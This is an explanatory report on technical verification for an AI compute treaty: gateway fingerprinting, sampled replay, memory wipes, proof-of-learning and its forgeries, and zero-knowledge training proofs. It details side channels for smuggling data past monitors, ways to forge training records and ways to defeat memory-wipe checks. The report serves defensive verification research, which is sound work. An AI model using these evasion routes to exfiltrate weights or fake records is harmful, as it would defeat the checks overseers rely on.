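Several kinds of sensor together should be harder to fool than one. For example, an antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock speed needed for the energy calculation. Kimpson and colleagues suggest this but leave it for future work.

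### Fingerprinting what goes in and out

A power sensor can suggest that a chip is training a model, but it can't show which model or on what data. A network tap can capture the data, depending on where it is placed. Baker and colleagues think it would be very difficult to tap the connections of individual chips, which carry terabytes per second. Links between servers carry around 100 gigabytes per second and are easier to modify. *The Life of a Token* (2026) notes that standard tools can often capture this traffic when it runs over Ethernet, the most common type of network.

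*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Naci Cankaya and colleagues, presents the most detailed design, which puts the tap at the edge of the data center. The design routes every cable to the outside through a gateway that fingerprints all the traffic, because a secretly trained model is of little use if nobody can get it, or its answers, out of the building.

When an AI model in the data center sends an answer to a customer, the gateway computes a fingerprint of the message, as in a commitment, and sends only the fingerprint to the verifier along a separate optical fiber. The prover keeps the full message. An optical splitter, a passive device that diverts part of the light in a fiber, gives the prover a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so the prover can recompute the fingerprints and confirm that nothing else is leaking out. Other splitters let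 the verifier watch the prover's equipment in the same way. Each side can therefore rely on its own processors and the physics of light, without trusting a chip that the other side made.

A cheater could try to hide information outside the text of the answer. Network messages also contain technical fields, such as port numbers, and the sender could encode information in the values it chooses for some of them, so the gateway overwrites those values with random numbers. If one side picked the random numbers, it could encode information in them too. Instead, each side commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines the two. The gaps between messages could also carry information, so the gateway holds messages briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.

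Later, an auditor can choose any fingerprint and demand the data behind it. The prover sends the data to a secure facility, where computers repeat the computation that supposedly produced it. This facility is much like the neutral data center that Harack and colleagues propose. The auditor can check just a random sample of the records. If the prover misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

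The design also has to keep the verifier from reading the prover's messages. If a message is very short, the verifier could recover it by computing the fingerprints of all the likely messages and looking for a match. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one Bitcoin-mining chip could recover messages of fewer than about seven tokens (words or parts of words) within a month. They would prevent this by computing each fingerprint over a longer stretch of traffic.

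Storing the messages is affordable. In a deliberately wasteful scenario, the operator of 100,000 chips would have to keep about 1,260 petabytes of them a year. That would take 45,000 large hard drives, costing about €22.5 million at early 2026 prices, less than 1% of the cost of the data center.

Cankaya and colleagues have simulated the gateway in software but have not built it. The simulation ran at about 39 megabits per second, roughly 2,500 times slower than a single 100-gigabit link of the kind a data center might use. Many of the parts exist. Other researchers have built devices that clean up the technical fields in messages at full network speed, and the German stock exchange uses dozens of precise network taps to record trades. The complete design is below even level 1 until someone builds a demonstration, which Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could do in a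 few months.

### What could still get out

The biggest known leak is in the AI model's answers. Repeating a computation doesn't always give exactly the same result, so the auditor has to tolerate small differences, and the prover could hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 chips generating text at full speed, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This leak would close if computers could repeat the work exactly. The prover could also send a message by faking hardware failures, but only at about 1,000 bits a day, or a line or two of text.

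The gateway mainly makes it harder to get the results of hidden computation out of the data center. It doesn't limit secret messages going in, and it can't stop hidden training inside. It works well against the theft of a whole model, which is a huge file, but less well if the prover leaves the secret model in place and wants only a few valuable answers, such as the solution to a research problem. Cankaya and colleagues accept that blocking every secret bit is probably futile, and they suggest adding taps on the cables between servers to look for the hidden computation directly.

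The design also assumes that someone is watching the site closely enough to rule out any other way of sending information. A hidden radio could bypass the gateway, and so could signals sent through the power lines. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has started to work out how to suppress such channels. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* starts from a standard formula for the most information that a channel can carry per second:

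$$C = B \log_2(1 + \text{SNR})$$

*B* is the range of frequencies available, and SNR is the strength of the signal relative to the background noise. Defenders can filter out frequencies, block the signal or add noise. Suppose they leave a cheater with 1,000 hertz and a signal one hundredth as strong as the noise. The channel could then carry about 14 bits per second. At that rate, leaking a one-terabyte model would take nearly 18,000 years, but leaking a page of text would take about half an hour. MIRI argues that there are only finitely many such channels and that defenders can cover them all, but it acknowledges that this is a strong claim and asks readers to look for channels it has missed.

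## Re-running a sample of the declared work

Fingerprints of a data center's traffic establish what went in and out, but they don't show that the declared model produced the outputs. Checking this requires repeating the computation. Repeating all of it would take about as many chips as the prover has, so the verifier repeats only a random sample.

### From a fingerprint to a verdict

MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* explains how this would work for a single customer request. The prover keeps the originals behind the fingerprints, along with a list of which fingerprints belong to which job and what model and software it used. When the verifier challenges a fingerprint, the prover feeds the original into a sealed-off group of computers in its own building, which run the job again and compare the answers. The group includes at least one computer trusted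 by the prover, one trusted by the verifier and one trusted by a third party, and it releases a verdict only if the computers agree.

The prover has to commit to its records before it learns which ones the verifier will pick, so it can't correct only those. The heavy computing can run on AI chips that nobody trusts. A small trusted computer gives the chip the inputs but not the answer the prover reported, so the chip can't produce a matching answer without doing the computation.

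If the prover can't produce an original that fits the fingerprint, it has failed the check. A rerun that gives a different answer is harder to interpret, because the prover may have lied about the software or a memory chip may have flipped a bit. MIRI's paper says the two sides need an agreed procedure for telling these two causes apart, but doesn't supply one.

### How many checks are enough

Suppose a fraction *f* of the records is false. One random check misses the false records with probability 1 − *f*, and *k* checks all miss them with probability (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

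$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^k$$

If 1% of the records are false, 300 checks have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of catching at least one. The total number of records hardly matters if it is much larger than the sample. The last column of the table shows how long 100,000 H100s would take to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations hidden behind the false records, if every record represents the same amount of computing.

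| Share of records that are false | Checks for a 95% chance of catching one | Time to hide 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 9½ months |
| 1% | 299 | 8 years |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 79 years |

Real records vary in size, and a cheater would use a few very large ones to conceal its hidden work. The verifier should therefore make each record's chance of selection proportional to the chip time it represents. The formula also assumes that a check always detects a false record. If a check detects one only half the time, the verifier needs about 600 checks instead of 300.

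The checks take little compute. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates that repeating 3,200 typical requests to a large model takes about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. One H100 could do that in under three hours at the rate used earlier.

Sampling can only expose false records. If the prover trains a model on the declared chips and writes no record of it, the verifier has no record of that training to sample, and every check of the honest records will still pass. Network taps help because they fingerprint all data that leaves the building over the network, whether or not the prover declares it. The verifier can also add up the chip time that the declared work should have taken and compare it with the time available. The difference is the most chip time the prover could have hidden on those chips. These methods can't detect work in a data center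 the verifier doesn't know about.

### Why honest repeats differ

Computers round numbers, and the order of addition affects the rounding. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 to get 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

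An AI chip splits each long sum among many small processors. How it splits the sum depends on the type of chip, the software version, and the batch size (the number of requests the chip handles together). A tiny difference in the result can lead the model to choose a different word, and the rest of the answer may then diverge. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, with deliberate randomness switched off, and produced 80 different outputs.

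A verifier that required identical answers would therefore constantly accuse honest provers, but tolerating small differences allows the leak of 0.1 bits per token described in the previous section.

### DiFR: scoring the differences

Karvonen and colleagues keep the tolerance but narrow it. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the software usually adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. The noise is generated from a starting number called a seed. If the prover has to use a known seed, the verifier can recreate the same noise, and the two results should differ only by rounding.

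The verifier runs the declared model over the prover's text and calculates, for each token,

$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})$$

Here ℓ is the model's score for a token, *g* is the noise, and *T* is the temperature, which controls how much the noise counts. The token the verifier would have picked is *t̂*, and the one the prover reported is *t*\*. If they are the same, δ is zero. If they differ, rounding could explain a lead of 8.31 to 8.30 for the verifier's token, but almost certainly not a lead of 8.31 to 2.00. The verifier caps extreme values, averages over many tokens, and compares the result with honest runs.

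The researchers tested this on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, and more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The most relevant cheat they tried was to store the model's weights with only 4 bits each instead of 16. That makes the model cheaper to run, so a prover could declare the full version, run the reduced one, and spend the savings on hidden work. DiFR separated the two almost perfectly within 300 tokens. (Its AUC, a measure on which 1 is perfect, was above 0.999.)

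Smaller deviations took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. A typical answer has about 600 tokens, so the verifier often has to judge a batch of answers together and can't tell which one was false. The method also did worse when the prover and verifier used different chips. With the largest model, the basic score could no longer reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, although other ways of combining the scores could. The researchers measured detection at false-alarm rates of up to 1%, so 300 separate tests of honest work could produce three false alarms.

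A second version of DiFR compares compressed snapshots of the model's internal state and needs only two tokens to detect the 4-bit cheat. But a prover could write any text, run the declared model over it, and submit valid snapshots. This version therefore can't show that the model chose the words, which matters if the text contains a smuggled message.

Most of these experiments involved the kinds of mistakes and shortcuts that commercial providers make. Karvonen and colleagues also tried one deliberate evasion, adjusting the temperature so that the output looked normal on average. A simpler test missed this, but DiFR detected it, which makes the experiment an early level 2 demonstration.

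### Reproducing every bit

Cankaya, who also worked on the gateway design, argued in June 2026 that most of the tolerance is unnecessary. He ran models repeatedly on rented Nvidia chips with standard software. As long as he kept the conditions fixed, he got exactly the same numbers each time, even on different chips of the same type. The exceptions came from routines, now rare in inference software, that add partial results in whatever order they finish.

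For everything else, the verifier needs to know the type of chip, the exact weights, how the prover split the model across chips, the software versions, and the batch size at each step. Of these, only the batch size changes while the model is running, and recording it takes one number per step.

Cankaya then wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates how four Nvidia chips (the A100, L40, L40S and H100) round numbers. In a test of one part of a small model, Qwen3-4B, it matched all 71 million intermediate values from a real chip. It also reproduced an A100's run of the whole model for two short inputs. It failed to match the H100 for inputs of 100 tokens, where Nvidia's software switches to a proprietary routine. A verifier with such a program wouldn't need to own or trust the prover's type of chip.

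With exact replay, even one wrong bit counts as a mismatch, which closes the leak through rounding. Rounding can also expose undeclared work, because adding a job to a batch changes the batch size, which usually changes the last digits of the declared answers. However, batch size made no difference to the result when the model was reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens.

This is a level 1 result because nobody tried to forge a record. The imitation program covers only inference, and it has not yet reproduced the mixture-of-experts designs that most frontier models use, although Cankaya got identical results when he reran several of those on real chips. Training uses more of the routines whose order varies, which is one reason checking training records is a separate problem.

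A commenter on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, the version of MIRI's paper on the forum LessWrong, objects that exact replay has to work across every library, compiler and custom routine at once, and that any software update can silently break it. The commenter says that doing this permanently for a whole fleet, including its training runs, would be "a stack-wide re-engineering nightmare". This seems too pessimistic for inference, because Cankaya used standard software without modifying it. But the commenter is right about updates, since a frontier company changes its software constantly and somebody would have to test the replay again after each change.

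### Amodo's pilot

Amodo is building a pilot system that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200s, but it has published no results so far. DiFR's tests used text that the researchers had generated and stored themselves, whereas the pilot will have to recover the model's inputs and outputs from raw network traffic. That traffic also contains file transfers, remote logins and scheduling messages, and MIRI's paper lists as an open question how much of it can be explained by replay. A working pilot with a cooperative operator would answer that question and be a level 1 demonstration. It would still need to be tested by attackers, such as the red team at Lucid's testbed.

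### Wiping the memory

Replay doesn't reveal what else is in a server's memory, such as a half-trained secret model. The verifier could require the prover to erase the server's memory from time to time and then reload only the declared software. To prove the erasure, the prover fills the memory with numbers that the verifier can check, which leaves no room for anything else.

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes how this works. The verifier sends a seed, and the machine calculates a long series of values from it and writes them into every available location. The verifier then asks for the values at random locations and allows one millisecond for each reply. A machine that had discarded some values to make room for a hidden program would have to recalculate them. Each value depends on many others, so recalculating takes at least 65,536 steps, and the processor Amodo tested can do only about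 40,900 in a millisecond.

Amodo tried the basic procedure on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap computer the size of a bank card, and erased more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of working memory and all of an attached disk. For AI hardware, Amodo measured how fast an H200 chip and a server processor could produce the values, then scaled the results up to one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system. It estimates that erasing the tray's working memory would take 43 minutes. Erasing the disks as well could take more than 24 hours, because the test disk slowed from its advertised 4,000 megabytes per second to an average of about 160. Amodo corrected these figures after its original post left out part of the security requirement.

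Some memory has to hold the wiping program. Amodo expects to reduce this to less than one gigabyte, which is still enough for a small model. It hasn't yet worked out how to wipe the network switches.

The larger weakness is that a prover can trivially defeat this kind of protocol if it can hand the calculation to another device, as Bursuc, Gil-Pons and colleagues, whose method Amodo uses, note in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*. According to MIRI's paper, fetching data from a neighboring server takes one or two microseconds, hundreds of times less than Amodo's time limit. Inspectors would therefore have to disconnect each machine from the others or wipe all of them at the same moment. A much tighter time limit might also work, but MIRI's author knows of no demonstration that timing over a network can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

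### What an "inference only" claim would need

The example agreement allows unlimited inference, so a prover has a strong incentive to declare that a data center runs only inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* argues that current prototypes would probably not stop such a data center from contributing to training. Much of modern training involves having a model attempt tasks and scoring the attempts, which is inference. The essay sets three targets and argues that meeting any one of them would probably make secret training impractical with today's algorithms.

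| Target | Best result so far |
|---|---|
| Declared work accounts for more than 95% of the chips' computation or memory | No robust demonstration |
| Memory wipes every few minutes | An estimated 43 minutes per wipe, without disks |
| Less than 0.01% of the output can carry hidden data | About 1% in replay prototypes |

The essay's author later added that meeting these targets at short notice seems feasible after all, and expected some prototypes within months. Exact replay is the most obvious way to reach the 0.01% target, if it works on frontier models and nothing leaks another way.

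A convincing test would run on a rack that serves real customers and continue through software updates and hardware failures. A red team would have full control of the servers and complete knowledge of the checks. On some days the team would run hidden work and try to get the results out, and on others it would do nothing, without the verifiers knowing which days were which. The report would have to include the share of chip time the verifiers couldn't account for, the amount of data that escaped, and the number of honest days they wrongly flagged.

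The acceptable amount of unexplained chip time also depends on how many chips the prover has. If 5% of the computation is unexplained, a state with 100,000 H100s would need about 19 months to hide a run of 10²⁶ operations, while a state with a million would need about two months.

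## Proofs of how a model was trained

Re-running customer requests can confirm that a declared model wrote certain answers. But the example agreement limits training, so a prover also has to support claims about how the model was trained, for instance that training took 5 × 10²⁵ operations on a declared dataset. Nobody can reliably work out the length of a training run from the finished weights, so researchers have looked for records that a trainer can keep during the run and someone else can check afterwards with a small fraction of the computation needed to repeat it.

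### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed the best-known scheme, mainly with stolen models in mind. If a company's model leaks and two parties claim it, the one that trained it should be able to prove that it did.

Training starts from random weights and proceeds in steps. In each step, the computer takes a small batch of data, calculates which change to the weights would reduce the model's errors on that batch (the *gradient*), and moves the weights a little in that direction. A setting called the learning rate controls how far they move. A proof-of-learning is a record of this process, and it works as follows:

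1. The trainer notes how it drew the random starting weights.
2. Every *k* steps, it saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. It also records which data it used in each step, a fingerprint of that data, and settings such as the learning rate.
3. It encrypts the record for the verifier, signs it, and publishes it with a date, so that nobody can copy it and claim to have been first.
4. In a dispute, the verifier uses a statistical test to see whether the starting weights look random. Then it loads a checkpoint, repeats the next *k* steps with the recorded data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

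The verifier accepts a stretch of training if

$$d(W'_{t+k},\, W_{t+k}) \le \delta$$

where *W*<sub>t+k</sub> is the recorded checkpoint, *W*′<sub>t+k</sub> is the verifier's own result, *d* measures the distance between two sets of weights, and δ is the tolerance. The tolerance allows for small rounding differences between honest runs, which build up quickly in training. Jia and colleagues measured this on a small image classifier with about 270,000 weights. When they repeated one step at a time, the error was about 0.1% of the distance between two independently trained models. When they repeated the whole run of 78,000 steps, with the same starting weights and the same data order, it was about 96%, so the result was practically an unrelated model. The verifier therefore has to check short stretches.

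To save work, the verifier checks only the few largest changes between checkpoints in each pass through the data. A forger who invented checkpoints would probably leave some large jumps between them, which these checks would find.

The scheme's main promise was that a forger has to do at least as much work as an honest trainer:

$$\mathbb{E}[C_{\text{trainer}}] \le \mathbb{E}[C_{\text{forger}}]$$

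Jia and colleagues argued that forging a training record should be expected to take at least as much computation as honest training. A thief has only the final weights and must reconstruct the path backwards, finding for each step earlier weights that would have led to the later ones. Testing even one candidate takes a gradient calculation, which is the same work as an honest training step, and the path must still lead back to starting weights that look random. Jia and colleagues supported the argument with experiments on two image classifiers, trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, standard collections of 50,000 tiny training pictures each.

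### Cheap forgeries

Five months later, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) showed in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* that a forger can invent a series of checkpoints without retracing the path. The checkpoints lead from a random-looking start to the stolen weights, each within δ of the one before. The forger then alters the training pictures with noise too faint for a person to see, until training on them barely changes the weights. When the verifier repeats each step with these pictures, the weights therefore end up within δ of the next invented checkpoint.

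The forged starting weights also passed the randomness test. The forger draws one random number for each weight in the stolen model, then puts the largest number where the model has its largest weight, the second largest where it has its second largest, and so on. The numbers have the right distribution, but they are much closer to the stolen model's weights than truly random starting weights would be.

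Zhang and colleagues' fastest forgery method worked with 1,000 to 6,000 steps on CIFAR-10, 1,500 to 4,000 on CIFAR-100, and 500 to 18,000 on ten categories of larger pictures from ImageNet. With fewer steps the verifier would detect the forgery, and with more the forgery took longer than honest training. If forging time is proportional to the number of steps, the quickest successful forgeries took about a sixth, three-eighths and a thirty-sixth of the honest training time, respectively. Forging was still faster when the forger had the slowest of four chips and the honest trainer had the fastest.

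All seven researchers behind the original scheme helped write a follow-up paper, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022). It found that Zhang's attack depended on checkpoints being far apart, so a verifier can counter it by demanding more of them. On CIFAR-100, the attack failed when checkpoints were ten times as frequent.

But they also found an easier attack that doesn't have this weakness. The forger draws a straight line from a random start to the stolen weights, saves evenly spaced points along it as checkpoints, and declares a learning rate close to zero. Updates at that rate barely move the weights, whatever the data, so the forger can fill in the rest of the record at random. The forged record passed on both CIFAR datasets even when the verifier checked every update. With checkpoints 100 steps apart, an honest trainer does work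 equivalent to running the model on 300 batches for each checkpoint, while the forger does the equivalent of one batch at most.

Another attack exploited the rule that the verifier checks the largest changes. In each pass through the data, the forger did a few stretches of real training, using a high learning rate to make their changes the largest, and made up the rest. With five checks per pass, the verifier always chose the real stretches. Choosing stretches at random would stop this particular attack.

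The tolerance is harder to repair. A smaller δ would catch more forgeries but would also reject honest trainers, because the rounding noise varies with the hardware and the stage of training. Fang and colleagues suggest making the tolerance depend on how far the weights moved:

$$\lVert g - g' \rVert < \alpha \cdot \min(\lVert g \rVert,\, \lVert g' \rVert)$$

Here *g* is the recorded change and *g*′ is the verifier's, so a forger whose weights barely move gets almost no tolerance. With α set to 1, this rule stopped all the attacks known at the time, but the researchers could not show that it would stop future ones. Showing this would require a better theory of the noise and a proof that knowing the final weights gives no shortcut to a valid training path. They concluded that nobody could yet prove such a scheme secure. Two years later, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still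 listed an attack-resistant version as an unsolved problem.

### Ownership and compliance

Even a working version of proof-of-learning would not meet the needs of a treaty, because it is designed to stop a thief who wants to avoid paying for training. A state that breaks the example agreement has already paid for training and wants to hide what it did, by leaving out a run or giving false data. Making forgery take as much computation as training would not deter a state willing to spend 10²⁵ operations on a false record for an illegal run.

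Proof-of-learning also shows only that a state did at least a certain amount of work to train a model, while the agreement limits how much it may do. Suppose a state uses 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations and wants to report only half of them. It could present the second half of the run as the whole run if it managed to pass off the halfway weights as a random start. Real halfway weights would fail the statistical test, which detected training after about seven steps on one of Jia's models and after one step on the other. But Zhang's sorted weights show that passing the test doesn't prove a start is random.

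Publishing a dated training record helps less in a treaty than in a dispute over a stolen model. A thief usually appears after the owner has registered the model, but a state that plans to cheat can start writing a false record on the first day of training.

### Transcripts and data checks

Shavit (2023) adapted the idea to treaties in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a language model from Google's DeepMind.) The prover keeps a *training transcript* for every model, with the training data, the settings and the intermediate weights. Inspectors could use it to check how much computation the training used, whether the data included code for cyberattacks, or how much of the training used trial and error. Shavit presents a design and lists how to check transcripts securely among the unsolved problems.

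Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) worked on that problem in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They require that a prover be unable to find a second dataset that would account for the same weights, even with more computation than the original run used. To make such a dataset harder to find, the prover commits before training to a random seed that determines the starting weights and the order of the data. It then can't choose convenient starting weights or reorder the data later. The verifier still repeats a few stretches of training, but it can also check every stretch with a test that takes less computation.

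The test that needs less compute relies on a language model temporarily doing better on text it has just been trained on. Choi and colleagues found this effect in GPT-2 and in the Pythia family of models, where it was clearer at 1 billion parameters (weights) than at 70 million. If the prover invented a checkpoint or skipped some of the declared data, the improvement should be missing.

For example, the verifier can measure how much the model improved on each text during one stretch of training, and draw a line that 10% of unseen texts fall below. Hardly any of the texts the model trained on should be below the line. If the prover secretly skipped some of them, the skipped ones will behave like unseen texts, so about 10% of those will be below it. This gives an upper limit on the share that the prover skipped:

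$$\text{share skipped} \le \frac{\text{share of declared texts below the line}}{\text{share of unseen texts below the line}}$$

If only 0.5% of the declared texts are below the line, the prover skipped at most about 5% of them.

The checks can use as little as 1.3% of the computation in the original run. Choi and colleagues report that the checks catch every known attack on proof-of-learning, but say the methods are not provably secure and will almost certainly miss a change to a few pieces of data. The verifier also has to see the weights and the training data, which rival states would accept only somewhere like the neutral data center that Harack and colleagues propose.

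The test for skipped data has another weakness. It can show that the model learned from the declared texts, but not that it learned only from them. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) compared the test with their own system and found that the test could not reliably detect added data. This matters for a treaty because a state that wants to hide training on cyberattack code would add that code to an honest dataset and leave it out of the transcript.

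### Accepting a claim unless someone objects

Optimistic verification accepts the trainer's result by default and lets others challenge it. A challenger repeats the training and compares its fingerprints of the weights with the trainer's. If the final fingerprints differ, the two sides compare those from halfway through. If these match, the dispute is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first. They keep halving the disputed part until they find the first step on which they disagree, and a judge repeats only that step. Finding it in a run of a million steps takes about 20 comparisons.

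The judge has little work to do, but the challenger still has to repeat the whole run, and honest runs have to match closely enough that a mismatch indicates cheating. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) worked on making runs match by controlling the rounding differences between chips. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that the approach still needs an outside auditor who can redo the training. For the example agreement, that would take another 30,000 H100s for three months and access to the prover's data. A verifier who can't do this will have to check a random sample of steps instead.

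### Proofs that keep the data secret

A zero-knowledge proof of training would keep the data and the weights secret, but it is slow to produce. The prover has to turn every operation in a training step, including the gradient calculation, into equations the proof system can handle, and some common operations don't translate easily. *zkDL* (2023), which describes itself as the first such proof for deep learning, had to develop a special method for ReLU, a function that just replaces negative numbers with zero.

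Liang and colleagues collected proving and checking times for several systems. One of the strongest, Kaizen, needed 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image classifier with 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving a run of 78,000 steps, the length Jia and colleagues used, would take more than two years. The verifier would need 0.13 seconds to check the proof of each step.

Proofs take less work if they cover only part of the training. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) recommends starting with fine-tuning methods that change only a small add-on to a finished model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a system of this kind. Its proof hides which examples the trainer used, but fails if the trainer swaps in forbidden data, skips an update or exceeds a quota. Such proofs could be useful for rules about dangerous data, but they don't show how much computation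 went into the original model.

Liang and colleagues' own system doesn't cover how a model got its weights, despite the words "proof of training" in the paper's title. The developer commits to a finished model, an auditor then chooses some test texts, and the developer proves the model's score on them. Because the model is fixed before the auditor chooses, the developer can't tailor it to the test. But a state could still pass with a model trained using 10²⁷ operations, so the method belongs with other ways of checking claims about a secret model.

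Its proving time still gives an idea of the gap. For a model with 13 billion parameters, Liang and colleagues estimate that one A100 chip would need 131 seconds to produce a proof for a text of 512 tokens. They reached this figure by adding up measurements of separate parts, using made-up numbers with the right dimensions, and did not prove a run of a real model from end to end. An A100 could do the underlying calculation in roughly a tenth of a second, so the proof takes more than a thousand times as long. With the same overhead on a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the 30,000 H100s that did the training in about three months would need more than 250 years to prove it.

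Specialized hardware might reduce this a lot. A 2026 paper by Peigné, Nguyen and Wang is titled *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, but Liu and Sharma class it as a formal sketch that relies on dedicated hardware. These proofs also provide only partial secrecy. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) explains that they hide the data and the model but reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

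### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma's system is much faster because it gives up part of the mathematical guarantee. They built it to help machine-learning researchers trust one another's published results. At every training step, their software records short summaries of the data, the weights, and the other information carried from one step to the next. After fixing the summaries from before and after a step, the software randomly decides whether to repeat that step and compare the results. The trainer can't know in advance which steps it will repeat. If it repeats 1% of the steps, it has about a 95% chance of checking at least one of 300 false steps.

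Training models of up to 2.02 billion parameters across two H100s took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. The software detected added, removed and substituted data almost every time the change was large enough to affect the model meaningfully. Liu and Sharma also tried to change a 100-million-parameter model's behavior without disturbing the summary of its weights. The software caught every attempt they report.

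The weak point for a treaty is that the repeated steps run on the trainer's own machine. A small program there makes the random choices and signs the record. Liu and Sharma scrambled its code and assume that the trainer can't forge, extract or alter the program. That assumption is reasonable for a public leaderboard of academic models, but a state could have specialists reverse-engineer the program, and if they succeeded, the state could sign any record. Liu and Sharma also describe a version that uses cryptographic proofs instead of this assumption, but the low overhead is for the scrambled program.

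| System | Largest model tested | Cost | What it proves | Who or what the verifier's side must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data checks by Choi and colleagues | 1 billion parameters, for the memory effect | As little as 1.3% more computation | The model learned from most of the declared data | The verifier keeps the weights and data secret |
| Kaizen | 10 million | 882 seconds per training step | Each step followed the declared method | Only the cryptography |
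| zkLLMPoT, by Liang and colleagues | 13 billion, with parts measured separately | 131 seconds per 512-token test | The score of a finished model | The auditor reports the result correctly |
| Training Witnesses, by Liu and Sharma | 2.02 billion | Up to 19% more time | The declared data and steps produced the model | A scrambled program on the trainer's machine |

These tests are further from frontier training than their parameter counts suggest. Liu and Sharma measured overhead during training on 100 million tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that is about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 50 minutes on one H100. A run at the treaty threshold is about 80 million times larger. It would also involve thousands of chips, hardware failures, and software changes partway through, and none of these systems has been tested under those conditions.

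### Attacks as evidence

When Jia and colleagues published proof-of-learning, they had a theoretical argument for it, and it had passed their own tests. By the invented figures used earlier, passing a test of that kind should have raised a skeptic's confidence only from 20% to 27%. Proof-of-learning was broken five months later, which fits that caution. This should affect how much weight anyone gives to Training Witnesses, which has so far mostly been tested against its own authors' attacks. Attack papers need checking too, since Fang and colleagues could stop Zhang's method by changing one setting.

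The forgeries exploited the tolerance and the choice of which steps to check, so they don't show that it is impossible to prove how a model was trained. Fang and colleagues also tried to find a genuine training path to the stolen weights by reordering the data and by inventing new data, but they found no way to do it with little compute. Repeating selected stretches of training is still a sound idea, and both Choi's checks and Training Witnesses use it.

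A useful test of training proofs would be fairly cheap. A developer could train a model with a few billion parameters, give outside teams the complete record, and offer a large prize to any team that gets the verifier to accept a record with false data or too little computation. The teams should be allowed to use more computing power than the original run, because a state could do the same.

### Runs that never enter the record

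Even a perfect proof covers only one model, so a state could prove everything about how it trained a legal model without disclosing that it had also trained an illegal one. The proof would still be valid if the illegal model were larger and had written some of the text used to train the legal one.

Transcripts are only one of three parts in Shavit's design, because to rule out another run, the verifier also has to account for the rest of the chips' time. In the second part, the chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights in their memory, and inspectors would demand a transcript that explains each fingerprint. If 30% of the chips had worked on a secret run, inspecting ten at random would have a 97% chance of catching at least one of them, provided that the prover had not tampered with the saved fingerprints. The third part is to track chips from the factory, so that the prover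 can't keep some of them out of the inspectors' sample. Shavit acknowledges that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips by 2023, many without the security features the design needs, and that governments might not be able to find them all. The system could not detect a run small enough to fit on the chips that governments fail to find.

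## Checking claims about a model without seeing its weights

Some treaty rules would apply to the finished model instead of its training. A state might have to show that the model it is using is the one that passed an agreed test, that the model scored below a danger threshold on questions about, say, biological weapons, or that it has no more than a stated number of parameters. A verifier could check all three claims if it had a copy of the weights, but giving it the weights would mean giving it the model.

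The verifier has to compare the tested model with the one in use to check that they are the same. The prover wants to hide the weights and the messages that its ministries or customers send to the model. The verifier has to hide only which messages it will check, and only until the prover has committed to its records.

Testing whether a model is dangerous requires more secrecy, because the verifier also has to hide its questions. Harack (2026) explains in *AI Verification* that a test of knowledge about biological weapons may itself contain some of that knowledge, and that a prover who knows the questions can train its model to pass the test without making it safer. Models can also learn test questions by accident. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite a study that found strong evidence of test questions in the training data of about half of the 31 models it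 examined.

The claim about size is the easiest to check, because the verifier doesn't need to keep any test questions secret. The prover may still want to hide the model's architecture (how many layers it has and how they connect). But size is the weakest indicator of danger, since developers keep making smaller models more capable.

### A test inside an enclave

A secure enclave can run a danger test without showing either side the other's secrets. Following the method that Trask and colleagues describe, it could work like this:

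1. The prover and the verifier agree on a testing program, and each reads the code.
2. The enclave starts up, takes a fingerprint of each layer of its software as it loads, and puts the fingerprints in an attestation.
3. Each side compares the fingerprints with the ones it expects. This works only if anyone who builds the program from its published source code gets exactly the same file. Otherwise, the verifier knows that the enclave is running some fixed program, but not which one.
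4. The prover sends the weights and the verifier sends the questions, over encrypted connections that only this enclave can read.
5. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

If the result is just "pass" or "fail", it reveals at most one bit about either side's secrets. Information barriers in warhead inspections limit disclosure in much the same way. The enclave could also release a fingerprint of the weights, so the verifier could later check whether the same model was in use.

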